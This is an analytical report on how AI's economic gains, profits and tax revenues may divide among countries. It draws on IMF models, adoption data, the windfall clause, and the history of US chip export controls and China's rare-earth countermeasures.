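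Racing can lower the risk of being overtaken while raising the other two risks. Rendall and colleagues give great weight to loss of control because it could end in human extinction. Someone could reasonably disagree if they thought that loss of control was very unlikely and that defeat by a dictatorship was likely and would be permanent.

Sharing safety research could reduce the danger without requiring either side to give up its lead. Rendall and colleagues compare it to the United States giving the Soviet Union information during the Cold War about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union remained an enemy, but the United States was safer if nobody could fire a Soviet missile without permission.

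## Economic data and models of how gains divide among countries

A lead in AI could make a country dominant through wealth instead of weapons, but only if the countries that make AI keep far more of the gains than the countries that use it. Economists' models mostly predict that rich countries will gain more than poor ones. They predict a much smaller shift between the United States and China, and most leave out the profits of the companies that make AI.

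### How AI could widen or narrow the gaps

Using AI can raise productivity anywhere. If a clinic in Kenya pays an American company $100 a month for a model that saves it $250, Kenya is $150 a month better off. Such gains could narrow the gaps between countries, because places with few doctors or engineers may have the most to gain from cheap expertise. But a country benefits only if many of its people do work that AI can help with and have the electricity, internet access and skills to use it.

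Profits from AI tend to go to those who make it. Economists call income above what a producer needs to stay in business "rent", and companies usually earn it because they have few competitors. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) warn in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a note from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), that the cost of computing and data could leave most of the rents from AI with a few companies and countries.

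AI could also take away the advantage poor countries get from low wages. Suppose a batch of customer complaints costs $20 to answer in a rich country and $5 in a poor one, so a company saves $15 by sending the work abroad. If AI can do the whole job for $1, the poor country loses $5 of exports and the AI's supplier collects $1. But if AI doubles what each worker can do, the costs fall to $10 and $2.50, and sending the work abroad still saves $7.50. Cheap robots could similarly bring manufacturing back to rich countries.

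In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) feared that AI would reverse what developing countries had gained from half a century of integration into the world economy. They argued that AI tends to reduce the need for labour and natural resources, which many of these countries sell. The point about resources looks doubtful for now, because data centres need a lot of energy and minerals, and Barhoumi and colleagues expect demand for both to rise.

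Capital may also flow to the leaders. In Che, Xin and Yoshida's *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (2026), well-prepared economies adopt AI early and immediately grow faster. Emerging economies adopt it later, and rising costs of capital hold back their growth at first.

### What the models estimate

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper subtitled "Mind the Gap", estimated how much AI would raise output around the world over ten years. They started with an assumed boost to productivity and scaled it for each region and sector. Relative to the same sector in the United States, a region's boost is

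A × (P × E) / (P_US × E_US)

P is a region's score on a preparedness index that combines digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. E is the share of the sector's workers in jobs highly exposed to AI. A is access to AI technology, which equals 1 when access is unrestricted.

For services and construction that countries don't trade, the United States has a preparedness score (P) of 0.77 and an AI exposure score (E) of 0.67. China's scores are 0.64 and 0.43, so its boost is 53% of the American one. Low-income countries score 0.35 and 0.47, so theirs is 32% of the American one. Their boost is smaller than China's because they are less prepared, even though they are slightly more exposed to AI.

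Cerutti and colleagues then put these boosts into a model of trade, investment and government policy. The table shows how much higher output would be after ten years with AI than without it.

| Region | If AI raises productivity a lot | If AI raises productivity a little |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
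| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Other emerging economies, mostly in Asia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

These differences would hardly change the balance of economic power. In the high case, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise by only 1.8% over the decade. One ordinary year of growth could offset that, since the IMF forecast 2026 growth of 4.5% for China, according to StratNews Global, and 2.3% for the United States, according to Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026). The gap between the United States and low-income countries would widen by 2.6%.

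Restricted access would hurt poorer countries more. If A fell to 0.5 in low-income countries and in emerging economies other than China, their gains would shrink by about one percentage point on average. The American gain would then be more than three times that of low-income countries.

The size of the gains is very uncertain. For the United States, Cerutti and colleagues at the IMF assume that AI raises productivity over ten years by 1.5% in their low case and 4.3% in their high case. Daron Acemoglu estimated 0.7%, because he expected AI to take over only 4.6% of tasks profitably. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated 6.8%, assuming that AI would take over about 30% of tasks and save more on each. Even the IMF's high case implies a yearly gain roughly equal to the one information technology brought to American productivity between 1995 and 2006, so it is of little use for estimating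 the effects of AI that could do most human work.

The ranking of countries is less uncertain within the model, but mainly because Cerutti and colleagues assume that regions with higher preparedness and exposure gain more. They acknowledge that counting exposed jobs may understate the gains in Chinese factories, where AI could improve the robots. The model mostly covers the benefits of using AI. It has no foreign ownership, so it leaves out the profits Americans earn from AI companies abroad and those foreigners earn from American companies.

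Two later studies reach similar conclusions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Growth in Advanced and Emerging Economies*, Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2026) used data on 56 economies and 16 industries and concluded that AI is likely to help advanced economies more in the short run. The Bank for International Settlements' *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (2026) reaches the same conclusion but finds large differences among emerging economies. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because all three studies treat preparedness as a main cause of the differences between countries. Kose and Stamm (2026) of the World Bank add that most research on AI and growth covers the United States and other advanced economies.

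The IMF has since raised the upper end of its range. In 2026 it estimated that AI could add between 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points a year to global growth in the medium term, according to StratNews Global. If that lasted ten years, world output would be about 1% to 8% higher, compared with 1.3% to nearly 4% in the 2025 paper.

Barhoumi and colleagues reuse the 2025 figures for individual regions but also consider much more powerful AI. At a workshop in December 2025, about 50 IMF staff and outside experts discussed what would happen if AI could do a wide range of mental and manual work by the early 2030s. They expected advanced economies, particularly the United States, to get a disproportionate share of the gains whether AI spread slowly or quickly. These are expert judgements and don't include figures for each country.

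The two IMF publications reach different conclusions about capital flows. The workshop participants expected rapid adoption to pull money out of less-prepared economies. In the 2025 model, advanced economies rely slightly less on foreign capital. AI makes their health care, education and other local services cheaper, their currencies weaken, and their exports rise enough to outweigh the extra investment. The workshop's view seems more plausible during a construction boom, when developers need money for data centres years before most users see any benefit. American growth already depends partly on such spending. The IMF credited technology investment with offsetting other pressures on the economy in 2026.

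### Who uses AI

Microsoft estimates how many people aged 15 to 64 use generative AI, which produces text, images or code. "Global North" and "Global South" in the table roughly mean richer and poorer countries.

| Share using generative AI | Second half of 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global North | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
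| United States | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| South Korea | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United Arab Emirates | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |

The first two columns come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The last column comes from news reports about the next edition. The Emirates figure is from a Thai-language report by RYT9 (2026), and the rest are from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

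The United States has the best models but ranks only 21st on Microsoft's measure of AI use, while the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, which build no frontier models, rank first and second. However, *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which developed the measure, found a strong correlation between AI use and GDP.

AI use grew almost equally fast in the North and the South between the first half of 2025 and spring 2026. The North's rate of use was 1.75 times the South's at the start of that period and 1.78 times at the end. Microsoft says the gap is widening, which is true in percentage points, as it grew from 9.8 to 12.6. The UN Development Programme warned in 2025 of a "next great divergence" between countries, but these figures don't yet show one.

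Much of the gap in AI use between the Global North and South comes from unequal internet access. In early 2026, 90% of people in the North had internet access, compared with 66% in the South. Among people with access, about 31% used AI in the North and 23% in the South.

Better models also help countries that didn't build them. Microsoft attributes part of the recent growth in Japan and South Korea to models that handle Japanese and Korean better. On one standard test, a leading model in 2023 scored 70% in English and 50% in Japanese. By 2025, on a harder test, a newer model scored slightly higher in Japanese than in English.

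Microsoft adjusts its data for differences in devices and internet access, but Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) cautions that coverage is weak in Russia, Iran and parts of China. The estimates also count someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe the same as an engineer who uses AI all day.

### Inventing a technology or spreading it

People have long disagreed about whether a technology gives more power to its makers or its users. In what political scientists call the leading-sector view, a country rises by dominating innovation in a few new industries. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who wrote that great powers had historically become hegemons through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". Profits from those sectors can then pay for more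 research and a stronger army. On this view, the country that makes the best AI should gain the most power.

Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, disagrees. He argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that national power has depended more on how widely a country adopts general-purpose technologies than on who invents them. This slow spread is called diffusion. On a 2025 podcast by the think tank ECIPE, he said that AI differs from electric vehicles or quantum computing because almost every sector could use it.

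One of his cases is the rise of the United States before the First World War. The leading-sector view would have favoured Germany, whose companies made more than 80% of the world's synthetic dyes and whose universities trained the best chemists. But dyes and other chemicals changed only a few industries at the time. Meanwhile, American manufacturers adopted machine tools, which cut metal so precisely that workers could assemble products from interchangeable parts. The method spread from guns to sewing machines, farm machinery, bicycles and cars.

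In Ding's account, the United States had shared technical standards and a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. In 1864, for example, the engineer William Sellers proposed a simple standard for screw threads that many American workshops later adopted. Americans had not invented most of the underlying technology, though, and British engineers had pioneered many of the early machine tools. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, American output per person was below Britain's in 1900, but by 1913 it was about 8% above Britain's and about 45% above Germany's.

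The case is persuasive about dyes, but it can't isolate the effect of diffusion because the United States also had a huge home market, plentiful land and resources, and mass immigration. American companies also invented a lot themselves, and by 1900 they made some of the world's best machine tools. Economic strength also took time to become military strength, as the American army was still small in 1914.

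AI that automates research could break Ding's pattern. A country could keep its best models at home and use them to invent drugs, materials and machines, leading dozens of sectors at once. AI that can work like a new employee might also spread without a large supply of trained engineers, though that would help followers as well as the leader.

However, faster research does not automatically produce faster growth, because the slowest tasks limit total output. Suppose a product takes 100 hours of work and AI can do 40 of them. If AI does its part ten times as fast, the product takes 64 hours, so the same workers can produce 56% more. If a better model works 100 times as fast, they can produce 66% more. But if the first model takes over 60 hours of the work instead of 40, they can produce 117% more. In this example, using AI for more tasks raises output far more than using a better model for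 the same ones, and Barhoumi and colleagues likewise think the share of tasks automated will probably matter more for growth.

The example favours users because it assumes that a better model only does the same tasks faster. If only the best model could do the extra 20 hours of work, the country that controlled it would gain much more. Barhoumi and colleagues say that automated research could lead to either limited or explosive growth, depending on how much each advance speeds up the next and how quickly researchers run out of easy discoveries. Ding's pattern therefore seems a good guide to AI that assists workers, but not to AI that replaces researchers.

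### Who keeps the profits

AI profits are most concentrated in chips. Nvidia reported net income of $72.9 billion on revenue of $130.5 billion for the year to January 2025, or 56 cents of profit per dollar of sales. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, earned about 40 cents per dollar in 2024. These margins are very high for manufacturers and suggest large rents, meaning profits above what a competitive market would allow.

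Synergy Research Group estimated in mid-2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received 63% of world spending on cloud infrastructure, which is computing rented from other companies. All three are American, but they compete with one another, and much of this spending is unrelated to AI.

Model makers had the weakest profits. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion that year on revenue of $3.7 billion. A company can therefore have one of the world's best models without profiting from it, though model makers' finances may be quite different now.

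In 2025, the UN's trade and development agency, UNCTAD, reported that 100 companies, mostly American and Chinese, accounted for 40% of the world's corporate spending on research and development. That figure covers all kinds of research, so it shows which companies can afford to compete in AI rather than how much they earn from it.

Cheap open-weight models limit what other model makers can charge. Suppose a task is worth $10 to a customer if the best closed model does it, and $8 if an open-weight model does. Anyone can host the open-weight model, so competition keeps its price near its running cost of $1, and the customer gains $7 by using it. The closed model's owner can then charge at most $3 before the customer switches. If the closed model costs $2 to run, its owner earns a rent of $1 per task. Without the open-weight rival, it could earn almost $8.

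If a better open-weight model raises the $8 to $9, the remaining dollar also disappears until the closed developer releases something better. Because Chinese open-weight models are only months behind, American developers have to keep releasing better models to keep their rents. The exception is work that no open-weight model can do well, such as the hardest hacking tasks, where the best closed models have few competitors.

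Prices have fallen, as this account predicts. Barhoumi and colleagues report that the cost of using some frontier models has dropped by over 99%. Falling prices don't prove that rents are falling, because running costs have also dropped and customers use far more AI. Open-weight models also aren't always cheaper to use, as US government tests of DeepSeek's V4 Pro showed.

Open-weight models reduce chipmakers' rents much less than those of leading model developers, because open-weight models need chips too. If low prices lead people to use more AI, Nvidia and TSMC may even earn more. The most durable profits in AI may therefore go to companies that don't make leading models, some of them outside the United States and China.

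History also suggests that users eventually receive most of the benefit. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators captured about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. This estimate is an average across many industries, and a company with as few rivals as Nvidia can keep much more.

A company's headquarters is also a poor guide to who receives its profits. Foreign investors own more than 70% of TSMC and a little under a fifth of all American shares, and the Japanese company SoftBank owned about 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025. A pension fund in Norway or Japan can profit from American AI. But small stakes don't give investors control, and the government where a company is based can still order it to cut off foreign customers. Owning shares also does little for the poorest countries, whose citizens have few savings to invest.

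Customers can be hard to locate too. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia billed 53% of its sales to customers outside the United States. It billed 18% of its sales to Singapore, but said that products shipped there made up less than 2% of its revenue.

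## Tax revenue when AI profits arise in a few countries

Governments get most of their tax revenue from wages and consumption, because both are easy to track. Employers deduct tax before paying staff, and shops collect it at the till. Profits are harder to tax, since a company can often move them to another country on paper. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, personal income tax and social security contributions brought in roughly half of all tax revenue in 2022, consumption taxes about 30%, and corporate income tax about 12%. Poorer countries, where many people work informally, depend more on consumption taxes.

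If AI takes over paid work, wage taxes will bring in less. In Korinek and Lockwood's model (*Public Finance in the Age of AI*, 2026), the most a government can raise from taxing labour, as a share of output, approaches zero as labour's share of income approaches zero. Countries where AI companies are based could tax those companies' large profits, but a country that imports AI could lose wage tax and gain little revenue to replace it.

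### A hypothetical example

Suppose firms in a country that builds no AI replace workers who earn 5 with a foreign AI service that costs 3. The government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%.

| | Change in tax revenue |
|---|---|
| Tax on the lost wages of 5 | −1.5 |
| Tax on the firms' extra profit of 2 | +0.4 |
| **Net loss** | **−1.1** |
| A 3% levy on the imported service | +0.09 |
| **Net loss with the levy** | **−1.01** |

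The levy would have to be about 37% to make up the whole loss, even if firms kept buying the same amount of the service.

About half of the loss arises because the supplier is foreign. If a domestic company supplied the service and the whole 3 was profit, the government would collect another 0.6. It would still be 0.5 worse off, because it taxes profits at a lower rate than wages. Countries that make AI can therefore lose some tax revenue too.

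The loss could also be larger than 1.1. The workers have 3.5 less after tax and the firms' owners have 1.6 more, so residents have 1.9 less to spend, and revenue from consumption tax would probably fall. The government might also have to pay unemployment benefits.

But the example assumes that the workers never find other jobs. If they find new ones at about 73% of their old pay, the tax on their new wages of 3.67 brings in 1.1 and cancels the loss. The government gains 0.4 if the new jobs match their old pay, or if the firms keep their workers and use the AI to sell 5 more. Faster growth elsewhere in the economy could also offset the loss, and in the IMF's models, AI raises output in every region. So a country that imports AI will not necessarily lose revenue. The risk is greatest if AI replaces workers faster than they can find new work.

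### Who may tax the profit

Most tax treaties let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed place of business there, such as an office or a factory. An AI company can serve millions of customers in a country from servers abroad, so it may owe no profit tax there. Many countries do charge value-added tax (VAT) when households buy foreign digital services. But businesses can usually reclaim VAT, so their purchases of AI services usually add no VAT revenue.

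The global minimum tax addresses a different problem, that of companies moving profits to tax havens. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15% wherever they book their profits. If a company books a profit of 100 in a country that taxes it at 5%, that country may collect another 10. If it doesn't, the company's home country may collect the 10, and if neither does, other countries where the company has staff and buildings may collect it.

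In January 2026 the countries in the OECD-led talks agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the last two of these charges, because the United States has its own minimum taxes. Other countries can still top up the tax on profits that American companies book locally. The exemption makes little difference to a country that only buys AI, because it had nothing to collect from companies with no profits, staff or buildings there.

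Another part of the 2021 agreement would have let the customers' countries tax a quarter of the largest companies' profits above 10% of sales, but the necessary treaty never took effect. The tax would have recovered even less than the levy in the example. If the AI supplier made a profit of 40% of sales, it would earn 1.2 on the service, of which 0.9 would be above the threshold. Taxing a quarter of that at 20% would raise 0.045.

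Some countries have introduced digital services taxes, which take a percentage of sales to local users. Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025) lists rates of 2% in the United Kingdom, 3% in Spain and 7.5% in Turkey. A company can't easily avoid such a tax by moving its profits, because the tax depends on where its customers are. The drawback is that companies can't deduct their costs. A 3% tax takes 7.5% of the profit of a company with a 40% profit margin, but 60% of the profit of one with a 5% margin. An AI developer that loses money would also have to pay.

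These taxes also mostly miss AI services. The EU may introduce a 3% levy to help fund its 2028–2034 budget. The levy would apply to turnover from online advertising, digital intermediation and user data, according to Gulf News' *EU targets Big Tech with new tax to fund budget*. Advertising inside a chatbot would presumably count, but the fees that firms pay to use a model apparently would not. If so, the levy would recover nothing in the example, instead of 0.09.

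Countries are also negotiating a UN tax convention, which *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) describes as an attempt to give developing countries a greater say. One of its two protocols covers cross-border services, including digital ones, and the other covers disputes. In September, the campaign network Eurodad noted in *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026) that negotiators had published formal drafts of the convention and both protocols, with about a year left before their deadline.

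A new convention would not automatically replace the thousands of existing treaties between pairs of countries. Some governments therefore want to oblige members to renegotiate those treaties, according to Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations*. But the United States walked out of the talks in February 2025, and the convention can't oblige it to give up any right to tax its own companies unless it joins.

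### American threats against digital taxes

US administrations of both parties have opposed digital taxes. In January 2021, the Office of the US Trade Representative found that the digital taxes of Austria, India, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom discriminated against American companies (USTR, 2021). In March it proposed 25% tariffs on some goods from those countries. It based the size of each country's tariffs on the amount it expected that country to collect from American companies through its digital tax, according to VATupdate's *USTR proposes 25% punitive tariff* (2021). The United States dropped the plan after the international agreement later that year.

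President Trump's recent threats have been much larger:

- **April 22, 2026:** US trade representative Jamieson Greer said that possible trade measures against digital barriers were already in draft, according to Hubacker (2026), in *Digital services taxes target of draft Section 301 actions, USTR says*.
- **June 2026:** Trump threatened 100% tariffs on French wine unless France dropped its digital tax, as Interia Biznes' *Trump grozi Francji cłami na wino za podatek cyfrowy* reported.
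- **June 26:** He threatened an immediate 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposed such a tax. Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026) quotes him as saying that it would override trade deals. The EU had ratified one with the United States only the day before, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*.
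- **July 24:** He announced an investigation of the EU's trade practices, this time over fines on American technology companies, as described in CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*.

Such threats sometimes work. Canada cancelled its digital tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. But Poland said it would continue work on its own tax despite the June 2026 threat, according to Trela's *Polska nie wycofa się z podatku cyfrowego. Jest odpowiedź na groźby Trumpa* (2026). The EU levy can also be seen as a response to such threats. European Council President António Costa proposed it in November to replace a disputed corporate tax, Euronews' *EU budget* (2026) reported. A week later, Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026), citing Politico, described EU leaders as open to a fight with Trump over the levy.

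The EU's proposed 3% digital levy would raise a modest sum for the large risk involved. EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* cites an estimate that it would raise about €35 billion over seven years, roughly 2% of the proposed budget. The estimate comes from a group that opposes the levy, and Costa's document gives no figure. The levy is not yet law, and EU governments would not return to the directive it requires until 2027.

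Trump might also find it hard to act as quickly as he promised. The Supreme Court struck down his "reciprocal" tariffs in February 2026, and the law he used to replace them allows tariffs for only 150 days. A 100% tariff on everything a country sells to the United States would hurt American importers too.

The dispute shows that the United States will defend its technology companies' foreign income, even against allies. It is less direct evidence about AI, because the taxes and fines mostly concern advertising, online marketplaces and social media. But the companies affected include Google, Amazon and Meta, which fund much of their AI development from those businesses. Washington would probably object at least as strongly to a tax on AI itself, since it regards leadership in AI as a national goal.

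### Other ways to raise the money

Korinek and Lockwood consider how governments could raise revenue in two stages of AI development. In the first, AI does most of the work but people still consume most of what it produces. For this stage, they propose that governments rely mainly on consumption taxes, which reach every kind of income once people spend it. In their model, a 25% consumption tax is equivalent to a 20% tax on wages and existing wealth (0.25 ÷ 1.25) and does not discourage saving.

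However, their model has only one economy. The foreign owners of an AI company do most of their spending at home, where an importing country's consumption tax doesn't apply. Some of the more specific proposed remedies have the same problem.

| Remedy | How it raises money | Main objection | Value to a country that imports AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token tax | A charge on the text, images or video that AI produces | Slows the use of AI if businesses pay it, and raises much less if they don't | Some, because the users are local |
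| Compute tax | A charge on owning AI chips or data centres | Discourages investment, and owners may build elsewhere | Little, unless it has data centres |
| Higher capital taxes | A larger share of profits and investment income | Discourages investment, except where it takes only rents | Reaches local firms but not the foreign supplier |
| Public stakes | The state owns shares in AI companies | The state has to pay for the shares and may lose money | Useful to states with savings |
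| Windfall clause | Companies pledge a share of extreme profits | Voluntary and hard to enforce | Depends on who receives the money |

Tokens are the small units of text that language models read and write. Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing them only when the customer is a consumer, because taxing business use would make production less efficient. But in the example, businesses use the AI, so a token tax with that exemption would raise nothing. A fixed charge per token would also grow relative to the price as AI gets cheaper. Ten cents per million tokens adds 1% to a price of $10, but it would double the price if AI became 99% cheaper. The price of using some frontier models has already fallen that much. A fixed charge is also hard to collect from people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

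For capital taxes, Korinek and Lockwood distinguish the normal return that investors need from rents, which are profits above that return. If a project needs a profit of 8 to be worthwhile and earns 20, the government could take almost 12 without stopping it. In practice, it is hard to tell a rent from a reward for risk. Investors may have funded a hugely profitable AI company only because one such success could pay for several failures, so what looks like a rent may be part of the return they needed.

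In the second stage, AI systems would own most capital and use much of their output for purposes that benefit no human consumer. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing them to harvesting a tree that is still growing, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best tax is about 4% of the AI's capital each year, equal to a common estimate of the rate at which people discount the future. Under other plausible assumptions, it is 11%. They don't consider what happens if the AI is in one country and the people who need the revenue are in another.

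Public stakes are one of the few remedies that work across borders, because a government can buy shares in foreign companies. The government in the example would need shares worth 22 to replace the lost 1.1 at a return of 5% a year, which is more than four times the wages that AI replaced. Share prices already reflect the profits that investors expect, so a late buyer gains only if AI companies do better than expected. Korinek and Lockwood see such stakes mainly as insurance, since they would pay most if AI transformed the economy and revenue from wage taxes collapsed.

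In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause, a company's advance promise to donate a large part of any extremely high profits from AI to good causes. A company might agree partly because the promise costs little while such profits are unlikely.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added the clause to Armstrong's model of a race and found that it could also make the race safer. A company that knows the winner will share the prize has less to lose by losing the race, so it has less reason to neglect safety. In the earlier example with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster was 60%. If each company pledges half its prize and values a donation 80% as much as having the money itself, then by the paper's formula enmity falls to about 0.28 and the chance of disaster to 28%.

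The clause is much less reliable as a source of public revenue. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with extreme profits might be powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it. Because no company wants to be the only one to sign, they propose a clause that takes effect only once every competitor has joined, but a single refusal would then block it. A country could also lose wage tax for years before any company's profits counted as extreme.

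### The American charge on chip sales to China

The United States has found a way, which most countries could not copy, to collect revenue from AI chip sales abroad. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for export licences. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chip there if the government received 25%.

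The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In January 2026 the administration instead announced a 25% import tariff on AI chips that pass through the United States on their way from Taiwanese factories to China. Although it is legally a tariff on imports, it works like an export charge on these sales.

Who pays the charge depends on how badly Chinese companies need the chips. Suppose a chip costs 40 to make and sells for 100, and the US government takes 25% of the price. If the price stays the same, Nvidia's profit falls from 60 to 35, and the government gains 25 but loses about 5 in corporate tax. If Nvidia can raise the price to 133, its profit stays at 60 and the Chinese buyer pays the extra 33, which goes to the government. Nvidia profits either way, so the charge takes part of an economic rent without stopping the trade.

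But the charge gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that it might otherwise refuse on security grounds. The revenue also depends on continued Chinese demand for the chips. After the August 2025 agreement, Chinese authorities urged companies to avoid the Nvidia chip it covered, and every sale that Nvidia loses to a Chinese chipmaker reduces what Washington can collect.

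## Foreign policy cases: chip controls, access to models and US–China talks

The charge on chip sales is one episode in a longer dispute over who may buy American chips and use American models. Because the decisions in that dispute are dated, a case study can show their order, the reasons officials gave and sometimes how one decision led to the next. But it can't show what would have happened otherwise, such as how DeepSeek, which trained a good model after the United States restricted chips, would have done if it had been free to buy them. Reversals help a little, because if a government lifts a restriction and nothing changes, the restriction was not the only obstacle.

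### Four years of chip controls

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has rewritten the controls several times, partly because Nvidia kept designing chips just within the limits.

| Date | American rule | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips that exceed two limits, one on processing performance and one on how fast chips exchange data. Also limits on chipmaking machines | Nvidia sold China the H800, which calculated as fast as the banned H100 but exchanged data more slowly |
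| October 2023 | No data-exchange test. Limits on processing performance, in total and per unit of chip area | Nvidia designed the H20 |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: licences worldwide, by tiers of countries, and controls on some models' weights | BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Washington changed its mind in July |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | Few Chinese orders |
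| November 2026 | Licences for chips in foreign data centres that rent a lot of compute to Chinese companies | Too early to tell |

BIS measures a chip's total processing performance (TPP) by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. The 2023 rule set the limit at 4,800. The H800 scores about 15,800, so the rule banned it. The H20 scores about 2,400, but its fast memory makes it much better at running finished models than at training new ones.

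Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia that it wasn't allowed to buy. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how BIS tried to stop this. Sellers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s, to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s, 2.7 times the threshold, to train V3, the model on which it built R1. The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a cluster between two buildings. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence.

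The threshold looks strict next to what Washington lets Chinese companies buy directly. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had reportedly approved about ten of them to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). That would be up to about 750,000 chips, roughly a thousand times the threshold. The two policies can still be consistent, because the US government knows who the licensed buyers are, and a foreign data centre may rent out newer chips than the H200, the best that China can buy.

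### The H20 and H200 reversals

In April 2025 the Trump administration barred Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. By July it had agreed to allow the sales, and in December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's processing performance.

Yet Chinese companies bought very few. In May 2026, CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* noted that no H200s had reportedly reached China, and blamed Communist Party restrictions on purchases. Fudan University puts more of the blame on Washington's conditions. Besides the charge on sales, Washington requires the chips to be tested in the United States, which made Chinese officials worry about tampering. In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still describing "a paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions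 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Whichever explanation is right, the ban can't be the only reason Chinese developers lack Nvidia chips. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society describes a disagreement inside China between the top AI companies, which want the compute, and security officials, who want to use American chips only as a stopgap. The result also counts against the American argument that sales would keep China dependent, since China's government can refuse the chips.

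### Smuggling and rented compute

Smuggling is one of two other ways Chinese developers have got restricted chips. In 2025 CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

Renting is legal below the new threshold, but it can be hard to distinguish from smuggling. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, serves Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, and investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. In November 2026 Bessent complained that Commerce had been late to restrict exports to the company. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have waited to avoid a "blow up"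 in relations with China.

The timing of the remote-access rule therefore seems to reflect American politics more than any new Chinese move. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head, and Morrison Foerster notes that people expected tough questions from Congress. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although BIS normally writes its own. Someone who knew only the dates could easily have read the rule as another step in a spiral of escalation between the two countries.

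### China's rare-earth response

China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for motors, missiles and factory machines. It has repeatedly limited exports of these and other minerals soon after an American move.

| American move | Chinese move | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| December 2, 2024: controls on the fast memory that AI chips need and on more chipmaking machines | December 3: ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | 1 day |
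| April 2, 2025: "reciprocal" tariffs | April 4: licences for seven rare earths | 2 days |
| September 29, 2025: export restrictions extended to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones | October 9: much wider rare-earth controls, covering some goods made outside China | 10 days |

China's October controls worked. Within weeks the two governments agreed a truce, described in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), under which China suspended those controls and the United States suspended its September rule for a year. Washington had previously refused to bargain over export controls. CSIS reports that in December 2025 the administration also paused planned sanctions over Salt Typhoon, a huge Chinese hacking campaign, amid concern that they could upset the deal.

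These pairs are some of the best evidence that the two governments react to each other. But ten days is little time to write complicated export rules, so Beijing had probably prepared the October controls earlier and waited for an occasion to use them. The April controls were a response to tariffs, which had little to do with AI. Both sides were also using trade rules rather than building weapons, so the sequence is evidence of reciprocity but not of military competition.

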